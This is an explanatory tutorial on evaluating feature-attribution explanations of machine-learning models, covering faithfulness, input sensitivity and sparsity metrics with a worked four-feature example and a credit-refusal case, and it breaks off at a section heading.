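# How to Evaluate Feature-Attribution Explanations: Faithfulness to the Model, Sensitivity to Input Changes, and Sparsity

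## What a feature attribution says and what the three kinds of test measure

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning a number to each input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph or an entry on a loan application. The prediction is a score, for example the probability that the photograph shows a dog or that the applicant will default. Each number represents how much its feature contributed to that score, and is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Developers use attributions to find out what a model has learned from its training data, and a doctor or a judge may see one next to the model's prediction.

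A feature's contribution only makes sense in comparison with something, so *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. Given a model $f$, an input $x$ with $n$ features and a baseline $x'$, the attribution is a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to $f(x)$. The definition doesn't specify how to calculate the contributions, and methods differ in how they do so.

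The simplest method, used by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, takes the gradient of an image classifier's class score with respect to each pixel. A pixel ranks high if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. This ranking can mislead when the score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as its only feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the entire score. Sundararajan and colleagues' Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplying the average by the feature's change from its baseline value.

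*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its SHAP method on Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching the features on one at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off random subsets of features, records the score each time and fits a small linear model to the results. The coefficients of that model are the attribution. For image networks, *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer (the last layer that still has a spatial layout) to draw a coarse map of the important regions.

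These methods often disagree about the same prediction. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, the median rank correlation between explanations of one prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Anyone who wants to use an attribution therefore needs a way to tell which one is better.

### Why there is usually no answer key

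An attribution can't be checked against the correct one, because nobody has the correct one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that if people understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues met a practical version of this problem. When an attribution looked wrong, no experiment they could think of could tell them whether the cause was the model, the attribution method, or the altered inputs used in the experiment. They abandoned empirical tests and argued instead from axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have.

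Knowing the model completely doesn't settle which attribution is correct either. Sarpong and Commey take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients credits each feature with one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature never changes, so the second gets all the credit. Each attribution is correct for its own baseline. Researchers can partly check attributions by planting a shortcut in the training data, confirming that the model has learned to use it, and seeing whether it ranks near the top of the attribution. They then know which feature should rank high in a model built for the test, but probably not much about what the exact scores should be.

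### Plausible and faithful are different things

Without an answer key, people tend to judge an explanation by whether it seems sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg call how convincing an explanation is to humans its plausibility, and how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process its faithfulness. An explanation can easily have one without the other. They give the deliberately silly example of a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will trust the model more when the highlighted words look meaningful, so they will make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlighting has no connection to how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases like a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation and takes the explanation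 to be the model's actual reason.

There is experimental evidence that this can happen with real methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, which erased what the networks had learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. An explanation of the network ought to change drastically in both tests. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that filters out negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed largely the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome depends on the data. Guided backpropagation also passed when the test used purpose-built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The verdict on guided backpropagation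 is therefore less firm than it looked in 2018, but the experiments still demonstrate that a good-looking map can depend very little on what a network has learned.

Judging an explanation by its plausibility can also lead to the opposite mistake of rejecting a faithful explanation because it looks absurd, and keeping a faulty model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed its predictions to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation was very likely right and the classifier faulty, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

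*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes a general problem with heatmaps, the coloured overlays that display an attribution on an image. If the heatmap covers a sensible region, the model and the explanation may both be sound, or both may have failed in ways that hide each other. If it covers an odd region, either could be at fault. Inspecting the heatmap more closely won't distinguish between these possibilities.

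The same confusion has carried over to language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) criticized research on these models' explanations of their own answers for concentrating on plausibility and lacking an agreed measure of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure proxies for it, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

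### The three criteria

If we can't determine the correct attribution, we can still check whether an attribution has the properties a good one should have. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) chose low sensitivity, high faithfulness and low complexity. They took their reasons from philosophy.

Low sensitivity draws on Lipton's view that a good explanation varies in proportion to changes in the thing it explains. If the input changes slightly and the output doesn't change, the explanation shouldn't change either. The same principle implies that when the output changes a lot, the explanation should too, but a low sensitivity score doesn't measure whether it does. High faithfulness goes back to Ruben's work on relevance and means that the features with large attributions should be the ones the model uses. Low complexity draws on Batterman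 and Rice, who defend explanations that keep only the relevant and representative features. People can't take in much at once, so an attribution that spreads its weight over thousands of features may be faithful but useless to a reader. LIME already traded faithfulness against complexity in 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words an explanation could contain.

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) arrive at much the same list for more practical reasons. Users assume that the explanation of one case carries over to similar cases, so an unstable explanation will mislead them. Unfaithful explanations lead to wrong inferences about the model, and complex ones take effort to read. They also include a fourth property, homogeneity, which is whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people.

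Researchers name these metrics inconsistently. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. The reviews they compare rarely use the same set of labels. The table gives the most common equivalent names.

| Criterion | Other names | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | fidelity, correctness, descriptive accuracy | the attribution with changes in the model's output |
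| Input sensitivity (low is good) | robustness, stability, continuity (all for the low end) | the attribution at one input with those at nearby inputs |
| Sparsity (the opposite of complexity) | compactness, parsimony, simplicity | the numbers within one attribution with each other |

"Sensitivity" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the predictions differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Bhatt and colleagues use the word for how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so a method should satisfy the axiom and have low sensitivity in their sense. "Robustness" is also ambiguous, because some papers use it to mean faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption that connects stability to faithfulness, which is that a model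 makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Anyone who accepts this can treat large changes in an explanation between similar inputs as evidence of unfaithfulness. It remains an assumption, though, and a stable explanation could still be wrong for every input.

Only the faithfulness score compares the attribution with the model's output. In Bhatt and colleagues' version, the evaluator replaces some features with baseline values and checks whether the output changes in step with those features' attributions. Their sensitivity score uses the output only to choose neighbours, which are nearby data points that the model gives the same output as the original. After that, it compares explanations only with each other. The complexity score doesn't use the output at all. An attribution method normally has to query the model, but the complexity score can be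 computed just as easily for a made-up vector. An explanation can therefore score perfectly on sensitivity and complexity even if it is unrelated to the model.

### A model with four features

A small model makes it possible to follow each metric by hand:

$$f(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3x_4$$

The input is (1, 1, 1, 1), where the score is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the baseline is (0, 0, 0, 0), where the score is 0. Features 1 and 2 each act alone, while features 3 and 4 only work as a pair, since setting either to zero removes the whole last term. The example includes this pair because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, reading an attribution as a faithful account usually means assuming that the parts of the input contribute independently, and these two don't.

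Five attributions will compete to explain this score.

| | Attribution | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2, 1, 1) | the Shapley values |
| B | (8, 0, 0, 0) | all credit to feature 1 |
| C | (2, 2, 2, 2) | the same four numbers for every input |
| D | (4, 2, 2, 2) | the drop in score from removing each feature alone |
| E | (0, 0, 0, 8) | all credit to feature 4 |

We derive A by switching on the four features one by one from the baseline and averaging what each adds over all 24 possible orders. Feature 1 always adds 4 and feature 2 always adds 2, so those are their averages. Feature 3 adds 0 in the 12 orders where it comes before feature 4 and 2 in the other 12, so its average is (12 × 0 + 12 × 2) / 24 = 1. By symmetry, feature 4 also gets 1. Integrated Gradients happens to give the same answer for this model. On the path from the baseline to the input, the gradient for feature 3 is $2x_4$,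 which rises steadily from 0 to 2 and averages 1.

D gives each feature the drop in score when that feature alone is removed. Removing feature 1 lowers the score from 8 to 4, a drop of 4, and removing feature 2 lowers it to 6, a drop of 2. Removing either feature 3 or feature 4 makes the pair's term zero, which also lowers the score to 6. The gradient at the input is also (4, 2, 2, 2), so the simplest method would return D too.

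A's numbers add up to 8, the score it explains. D's add up to 10 because D counts the pair's contribution twice, once for each partner. Each of D's four numbers still correctly gives the effect of removing one feature and keeping the rest, whereas A divides the score into shares. The correct total is little reason to prefer A, since B, C and E also add up to 8.

B ranks the correct feature first but assigns it twice its actual contribution. Someone who believed B would expect deleting the other three features to leave the score unchanged, but it would cut the score in half.

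C gives all four features the same value, although feature 1 contributes as much to the score as the other three together. More seriously, C never changes, so it carries no information about the model or the input. Even at the all-zero input, where the score is 0, it gives every feature a value of 2.

E is false. It gives all the credit to feature 4, which can account for at most 2 points, and only in combination with feature 3. It gives none to the feature that accounts for half of the score. But E contains the same numbers as B in a different order, so any measure of how concentrated an attribution is must give both the same value.

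## Deciding what claim the explanation makes before scoring it

Attributions A and D give features 3 and 4 different numbers, but A correctly describes each feature's share of the score, and D correctly describes the effect of removing a single feature. If an evaluator scores them without choosing between these readings, the winner will be the attribution whose reading better fits the metric's formula. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that researchers should expect such conflicts. They consider "faithful" an incompletely specified requirement, which demands accuracy but leaves open what the explanation claims.

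Settings that look like technical details partly determine what an explanation claims. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics, list normalisation and the use of signed or unsigned attributions among the settings that usually influence results significantly.

### Which output, and for which class

A classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. An evaluator can explain either a class's logit or its probability. A related quantity is the class's log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is its probability. With two classes, the log-odds equals the class's logit minus the other class's logit.

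Probabilities hardly change once the model is confident. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital triage note with two redundant warning signs. Removing one of them lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Using probabilities also distorts the relative importance of features. Suppose the four-feature model's score is a log-odds, and removing feature 1 lowers it twice as much as removing feature 2. The corresponding drops in probability are 0.0177 and 0.0021, which makes feature 1 look about eight times as important. Attribution D, which is exact on the log-odds scale, would therefore be badly wrong if the evaluator compared its values with changes in probability.

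*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, gives an example of how explaining the probability instead of the logit can mislead. The logit is $x_1 + x_2$ and the baseline is zero, where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, and the first feature gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. At (100, 100) the first feature adds twice as much to the logit but gets only 0.25, because it shares the same rise with the second feature. DeepLIFT therefore explains the logit. Gradients of the probability have a similar problem, as *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out. Softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99.

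Logits also have a weakness, because adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to alter a network without changing any of its probabilities. For a picture of a soccer ball, the alteration changed Grad-CAM's logit heatmaps but not its probability heatmaps. It's hard to see how a heatmap can explain a prediction if it can change while every prediction stays the same.

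The log-odds of the explained class against all the others avoid both problems, because they depend only on the probabilities and don't flatten out near 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* uses them for decisions with more than two classes. Log-odds go to infinity as the probability approaches 1, so the evaluator has to cap the probability. In that paper, moving the cap made almost no difference, with rank correlations above 0.998.

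These choices can matter a lot in practice. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) explained the same output token through its logit, its log-probability and its probability, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens. The rank correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. The lowest was between log-probability and probability. (A plain gradient would rank the tokens identically for those two, since one gradient is a multiple of the other, so the difference presumably comes from a method that averages gradients over several inputs.)

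Whether it is better to explain a network's probabilities or its logits depends on the attribution method. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained image networks to output a chosen class whenever a planted trigger appeared, so they knew which pixels mattered. They then replaced the highest-ranked pixels with those from the clean image and checked whether the trigger still worked. Methods like Grad-CAM tended to do better when they explained probabilities, and methods like Integrated Gradients when they explained logits. Results for plain gradients and closely related methods fluctuated. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew.

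The evaluator also has to choose which class's score to explain. Someone who wants to know why the model made its decision needs the predicted class. A developer investigating a mistake may prefer the true class, to see what held its score down. Shanklin and colleagues use the predicted class and hold it fixed while the input changes. Tracking whichever class has the highest probability can hide a large change. For example, if the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while "cat" rises to 0.8, the highest probability falls by only 0.1.

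Even when the class is fixed, an explanation may not be specific to it. A feature that adds 3 to every logit gets an attribution of 3 for the "dog" logit but doesn't favour dogs over cats. A contrastive explanation, which explains the gap between one class and the others, gives this feature zero. In Yang and colleagues' tests, contrastive explanations did about as well as hand-picked outputs for methods like Integrated Gradients. A class-agnostic heatmap, which shows what the network responds to in general, can still be useful to a developer, but a metric that tracks one class's score is a poor test of it.

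### Features, signs and ties

Features can be single pixels or patches, tokens or whole phrases. Small units give detail, but removing one pixel rarely changes the model's output, and some features only make sense together. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, treat a borrower's credit limit, balance and utilization as one feature. Utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one of the three alone produces a record that no applicant could have. But a large value for the group doesn't show whether the balance is too high or the limit too low.

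Grouping features can remove a difference between attributions. If features 3 and 4 of the example become one unit, the Shapley values and the single-removal drops are both (4, 2, 2), so A and D no longer differ. The evaluator has to form the groups before calculating the attribution, because a group's Shapley value is not generally the sum of its members' values.

When some attributions are negative, features can be ranked by signed or absolute value, and the metric has to treat signs in the same way as the ranking. Suppose a feature has an attribution of −5, the largest in size. It comes last in a signed ranking and first in an absolute one. Removing it raises the model's score, which counts against the absolute ranking if the metric credits only falls in the score, but in its favour if the metric credits changes in either direction. Yang and colleagues found that gradient methods consistently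 did better with absolute values. A likely reason is that a gradient's sign only shows which way the score would move if the pixel got brighter. They kept the signs for Integrated Gradients, whose values add up to the difference in score only with their signs included.

Tie-breaking can give a good score to an attribution that contains no information. Suppose we keep the example's two highest-ranked features and set the others to zero. C rates all four features equally, so a program that breaks ties by feature number keeps features 1 and 2, and the score is 6. No other pair does better, and A gets the same score. C scores this well only because the features happen to be numbered in order of importance. Averaged over all six possible pairs, its score is only 3.33. Shanklin and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule, which makes a result reproducible but doesn't remove this kind of luck, whereas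 averaging over random orders does.

### Why "faithful" is an unfinished requirement

With these settings fixed, two evaluators can still disagree about which explanation is more faithful. To find out where they differ, Shanklin and colleagues break each metric down into three components:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega)\,]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, and $\nu$ determines which comparisons $\omega$ the evaluator makes between the original input and altered ones. The rule $\ell$ determines what counts as a favourable response from the model in each comparison. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number, usually a mean and sometimes a correlation. They rewrote eight published metrics in this form and sorted them into three groups.

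| Group | What earns a good score | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attribution values predict or track changes in the model score | infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the highly ranked features moves the model score | comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | The highly ranked features alone support a high score, or disturbing the rest changes little | sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

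Two metrics are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model score and some input, they rank some pair of explanations in strictly opposite orders. One such case is enough, so metrics that meet the definition may conflict often or rarely.

A and D can be scored in two ways that differ only in the comparisons used. For each comparison, the evaluator adds up the attributions of the removed features, treats the sum as the predicted drop in score, and squares its difference from the actual drop. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, D predicts every drop correctly, so its error is 0. A predicts a drop of 1 for each of features 3 and 4, where the actual drop is 2, so its mean error is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. If the evaluator removes all four features at once, A correctly predicts a drop of 8, while D predicts 10 and has an error of 4.

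Removing all the features at once also gives B, C and E perfect scores, since their values add up to 8 as well. So some ways of completing the requirement are plainly bad.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model for which one attribution exactly matched the drop in output from removing each feature, so its infidelity was zero. But it came last of three attributions when the evaluator kept only its two highest-ranked features, and last again when the evaluator removed those two. The features interacted so strongly that their individual effects were a poor guide to their effects in pairs.

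Their argument that the requirement itself is incomplete doesn't depend on any of these formulas. An explanation can be judged accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and an attribution alone doesn't make one. A set of highlighted words might mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they would be enough to produce it. A vector of numbers might predict the effect of removing each feature, or it might only rank the features or pick out the top few. How people use the explanation has to determine which of these it means.

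### The reasons for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their view on adverse action notices. A US lender that refuses credit must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule by the federal consumer finance regulator (CFPB), requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. In April 2026 the CFPB removed liability for unintentional discriminatory effects from the same regulation (National Law Review, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*), but it kept the duty to give reasons.

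The procedure they examine comes from Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). It compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then divides the difference in the log-odds of default among the applicant's characteristics using Baseline Shapley, which calculates Shapley values with the reference profile as the baseline. The characteristics with the largest shares become the reasons given for the refusal.

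In their illustration, which uses simulated data, applicants with a predicted default probability above 25% are refused. The reference, which has the 75th-percentile value of every predictor, has a probability of 1.6%, and one refused applicant has 29.4%. The difference in log-odds is 3.24. After they merge ten correlated predictors into five groups, credit age accounts for 1.93 of this difference and recent credit inquiries for 1.17, so these become the two reasons given for the refusal. For another applicant, merging three measures of late payment changes the value for credit age from 1.57 to 1.79, although credit age isn't merged with anything.

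Nair and colleagues don't present this as a faithfulness metric, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it ranks possible notices exactly as one would. For a notice $N$ that names $k$ factors, the metric is

$$\text{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

where $s$ is the log-odds of default and $x^{\setminus D}$ is the application with a group of factors $D$ set to the reference's values. A notice scores well if the log-odds fall most when $D$ contains many of the factors it names. The procedure's weighting draws very small and very large groups more often than middling ones. Writing it this way exposes two choices in the comparisons that need a justification: the reference, and the treatment of factors that act together.

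There are fairly good reasons to use a reference close to the approval threshold here. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. One of the regulator's two example methods also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration compares someone just over the limit with someone far below it. The regulation doesn't require such a reference, however, since its other example uses the average of all applicants.

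Even when the reference is limited to near-passing applicants, the choice among them can change the leading reason for a refusal. In a simulation, Burakov and Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, compared each refused applicant with 50 near-passing ones. Choosing the 50 most similar instead of a random 50 changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. In one case, which they picked because it was extreme, the leading reason changed from late payments to heavy use of credit for the same applicant and model.

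How to divide joint effects among features remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the log-odds, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 each to credit history and utilization, so a notice listing two reasons would give late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would remove all 4 points. If the credit file has that figure wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

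This is the same disagreement as the one between A and D, but here the outcome affects someone. Ranking factors by their individual effects, as D does, doesn't always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing only one changes nothing, so the ranking assigns no blame to either. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question unresolved, and they don't examine whether the setting justifies the response rule or the correlation.

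### Different claims or faulty measurements?

A less forgiving view is that faithfulness is a single quantity and the metrics measure it badly. There is evidence for this, since removing features creates inputs unlike any in the training data, and the model's scores on them may mean little. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods on two popular removal metrics depends heavily on what the evaluator substitutes for the removed features.

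Shanklin and colleagues answer that their framework reproduces each metric's rankings exactly, so the metrics must differ in what they define, not in how well they measure it. This isn't very convincing by itself, because describing exactly what a badly built thermometer responds to doesn't make it a good thermometer. Their argument about claims is stronger, and the four-feature model supports it. In that model, the formula is known, every input is legitimate and nothing has to be estimated, but A and D still change places, so better measurement can't prevent the change.

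Deciding on the claim first can resolve other disagreements too. If an image metric reverses its ranking when grey patches replace blurred ones, an evaluator who attributes the reversal to different claims should be able to state both claims. Shanklin and colleagues accept that changing the reference may change the question or may only add noise. In the credit simulation, the 32% reflects a real difference between two questions if the lender has a reason to prefer similar applicants, but it is closer to noise, and a worrying amount of it, if the lender considers both groups equally suitable.

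Letting evaluators choose the specification gives them some room to cheat. A lender, for example, could try several specifications and report the one that its explanations pass. Writing down the claim, and the reason for choosing it, before calculating any scores guards against this.

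## Removing features in order of importance and watching the prediction

People usually take an attribution to mean that the prediction depends most on the top-ranked features. An evaluator can test this by removing features in ranked order, starting from the top. The prediction score should fall sharply after the first few removals if the ranking is right, but will stay high for longer if it is wrong.

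1. Choose the score and the class, and record the score for the intact input.
2. Sort the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
3. Replace the top feature with its baseline value and record the score again.
4. Replace the next feature as well, without restoring the first, and continue until all the features, or a fixed share of them, are gone.
5. Plot the scores against the number of removals. This is the deletion curve. Reduce it to one number, such as the area under it.
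6. Do the same for random orders, to see what an explanation with no information would get.

The ranking stays fixed, so the evaluator doesn't recalculate the attribution after each removal. The steps are the same whatever replaces a removed feature.

### Seven versions of the test

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, tested heatmaps for photographs by generalizing an earlier test in which Bach and colleagues flipped single pixels in binary images. They replaced blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, starting with the highest-ranked block and stopping after 100 blocks, which cover 15.7% of an image. They then averaged the drop in the score over all the steps to get the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

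Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produced the best heatmaps on all three datasets. It passes the prediction score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The comparison with a random removal order revealed that gradient heatmaps did worse than random on one dataset, whose images came from a different source than the network's training images.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) measures the area under the curve instead, so lower is better. The paper calls this metric deletion and pairs it with insertion, which starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels, highest-ranked first. A good ranking makes the score rise early, so a larger area is better.

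For text classifiers, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses two measures to test the highest-ranked words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when those words are deleted. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so a low value is good. Negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues set the number of words to the average length of the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. They also averaged both scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

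*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for tabular data, adds random noise to features instead of removing them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average absolute change in the predicted probability when noise is added to the highest-ranked features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same measure for the remaining features. Comprehensiveness instead uses the signed change, so a rise in the probability lowers the score.

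In the formulas below, $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked features and $\bar{S}_k$ is the set of the rest. $x^{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ replaced, $x^{S}$ is the input with everything except $S$ replaced, and $\tilde{x}^{S}$ is the input with noise on $S$. $N$ is the number of features, and $L$ is the number of removals.

| Metric | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
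| AOPC | $\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} [f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S_k})]$ | higher |
| Deletion | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x^{\setminus S_k})$ | lower |
| Insertion | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x^{S_k})$ | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | $f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S_k})$ | higher |
| Sufficiency | $f(x) - f(x^{S_k})$ | lower |
| PGI | $\mathbb{E}\,\lvert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{S_k})\rvert$ | higher |
| PGU | $\mathbb{E}\,\lvert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{\bar{S}_k})\rvert$ | lower |

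Keeping only the top $k$ features is the same as removing all the others, so sufficiency is comprehensiveness for the features that the explanation left out. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) similarly point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that inserting the most important features first amounts to deleting the least important ones first.

### Scoring the five attributions

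Attribution A, (4, 2, 1, 1), puts feature 1 first and feature 2 second. Features 3 and 4 tie, but the model treats them alike, so their order makes no difference. Removing the features in this order takes the score from 8 to 4, 2, 0 and 0. We calculate the area with the trapezoid rule and make the whole curve one unit wide, so each of the four steps is a quarter wide:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{8}{2} + 4 + 2 + 0 + \frac{0}{2}\right) = 2.5$$

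No other order gives a smaller area. The plain average in the table gives 1.5, but the difference comes only from the curve's two end points, which are the same for every attribution, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The random control averages over all 24 possible orders. Its average scores are 8, 5.5, 3.33, 1.5 and 0, and its average area is about 3.58.

E, (0, 0, 0, 8), ranks feature 4 first and the other three equally. If we break the ties by removing feature 3, then 2, then 1, the scores are 8, 6, 6, 4 and 0, and the area is 5, the worst possible.

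We compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency using the top two features. Deleting A's top two leaves a score of 2, so comprehensiveness is 8 − 2 = 6. Keeping only those two leaves a score of 6, so sufficiency is 8 − 6 = 2. A random pair gets 4.67 on both. The values in the next table are averages over all ways of breaking ties.

| | Deletion (low) | Insertion (high) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Sufficiency (low) |
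|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 2, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| B (8, 0, 0, 0) | 2.67 | 4.67 | 6 | 3.33 |
| C (2, 2, 2, 2) | 3.58 | 3.58 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| D (4, 2, 2, 2) | 2.67 | 4.67 | 6 | 3.33 |
| E (0, 0, 0, 8) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5.33 |

All four metrics rank A first or joint first and E last, and C gets exactly the random score. These results are reasonably good for tests that require so little computation.

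### Only the order counts

The rows for B and D are identical, although D is exact about single removals and B isn't. These metrics use only the ranking of the features, and both B and D put feature 1 first and leave the other three tied. B's deletion area is 2.5, the same as A's, if the ties are broken in A's order, and 3 if they are broken in the reverse order.

*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an even simpler example. One method assigns three features the values 1, 2 and 3, and another assigns them 1, 1.1 and 100. Both methods get the same deletion score, even though the first rates the third feature slightly above the others and the second rates it as practically the only one that matters.

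Ignoring the attribution values does no harm if the explanation is meant only to rank the features. But someone who sees a bar chart of attributions will interpret the lengths of the bars, so the evaluator also needs a metric that uses the values.

Some features will also rank lowest even when every feature matters. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict house prices and wine quality. They changed the features with attributions close to zero, and on average 26% to 33% of these still shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than a set tolerance. Spieker and colleagues don't conclude that the explainers were wrong. The models may use all the features, or the low-ranked ones may matter in combination with others.

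### False inclusions and omissions

A ranking can wrongly place an irrelevant feature near the top (a false inclusion) or a relevant one near the bottom (an omission). Deletion, AOPC and PGI test the top of the ranking. If removing the first features barely changes the score, the explanation has probably included something irrelevant. PGU and the reverse deletion curve, which removes the least important features first, test the bottom. A large change in the score when these low-ranked features are perturbed or removed indicates an omission.

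Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both test for omissions. If the explanation misses a feature that the model needs, deleting the selected features may leave the model's score too high, and keeping only those features may leave it too low. Neither test lowers an explanation's rating for including irrelevant features, so an explanation that selects all four features of the example gets a perfect 8 on comprehensiveness and a perfect 0 on sufficiency. Fixing the number of features prevents this, but then every false inclusion takes the place of a relevant feature, and the evaluator can't tell from the test result which of the two errors occurred.

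Li, Zhang and colleagues propose separate scores for false inclusions and omissions. Soundness is the share of the total attribution that falls on features the model uses, so false inclusions lower it. Completeness is the share of the model's predictive information that lies in features with a non-zero attribution, so omissions lower it. If we measure predictive information by the Shapley values, B has a soundness of 100% and a completeness of 50%, because it includes only one feature, which the model uses, and omits three others that account for 4 of the 8 points.

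For a real model, nobody knows which features carry predictive information, so the soundness procedure estimates this. It starts from empty inputs, adds features across a whole dataset, highest-ranked first, and measures the model's accuracy after each step. If accuracy rises by less than a threshold, the features added in that step count as false inclusions. Unlike a deletion score, the result depends on how much attribution those features had.

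### Partners and stand-ins

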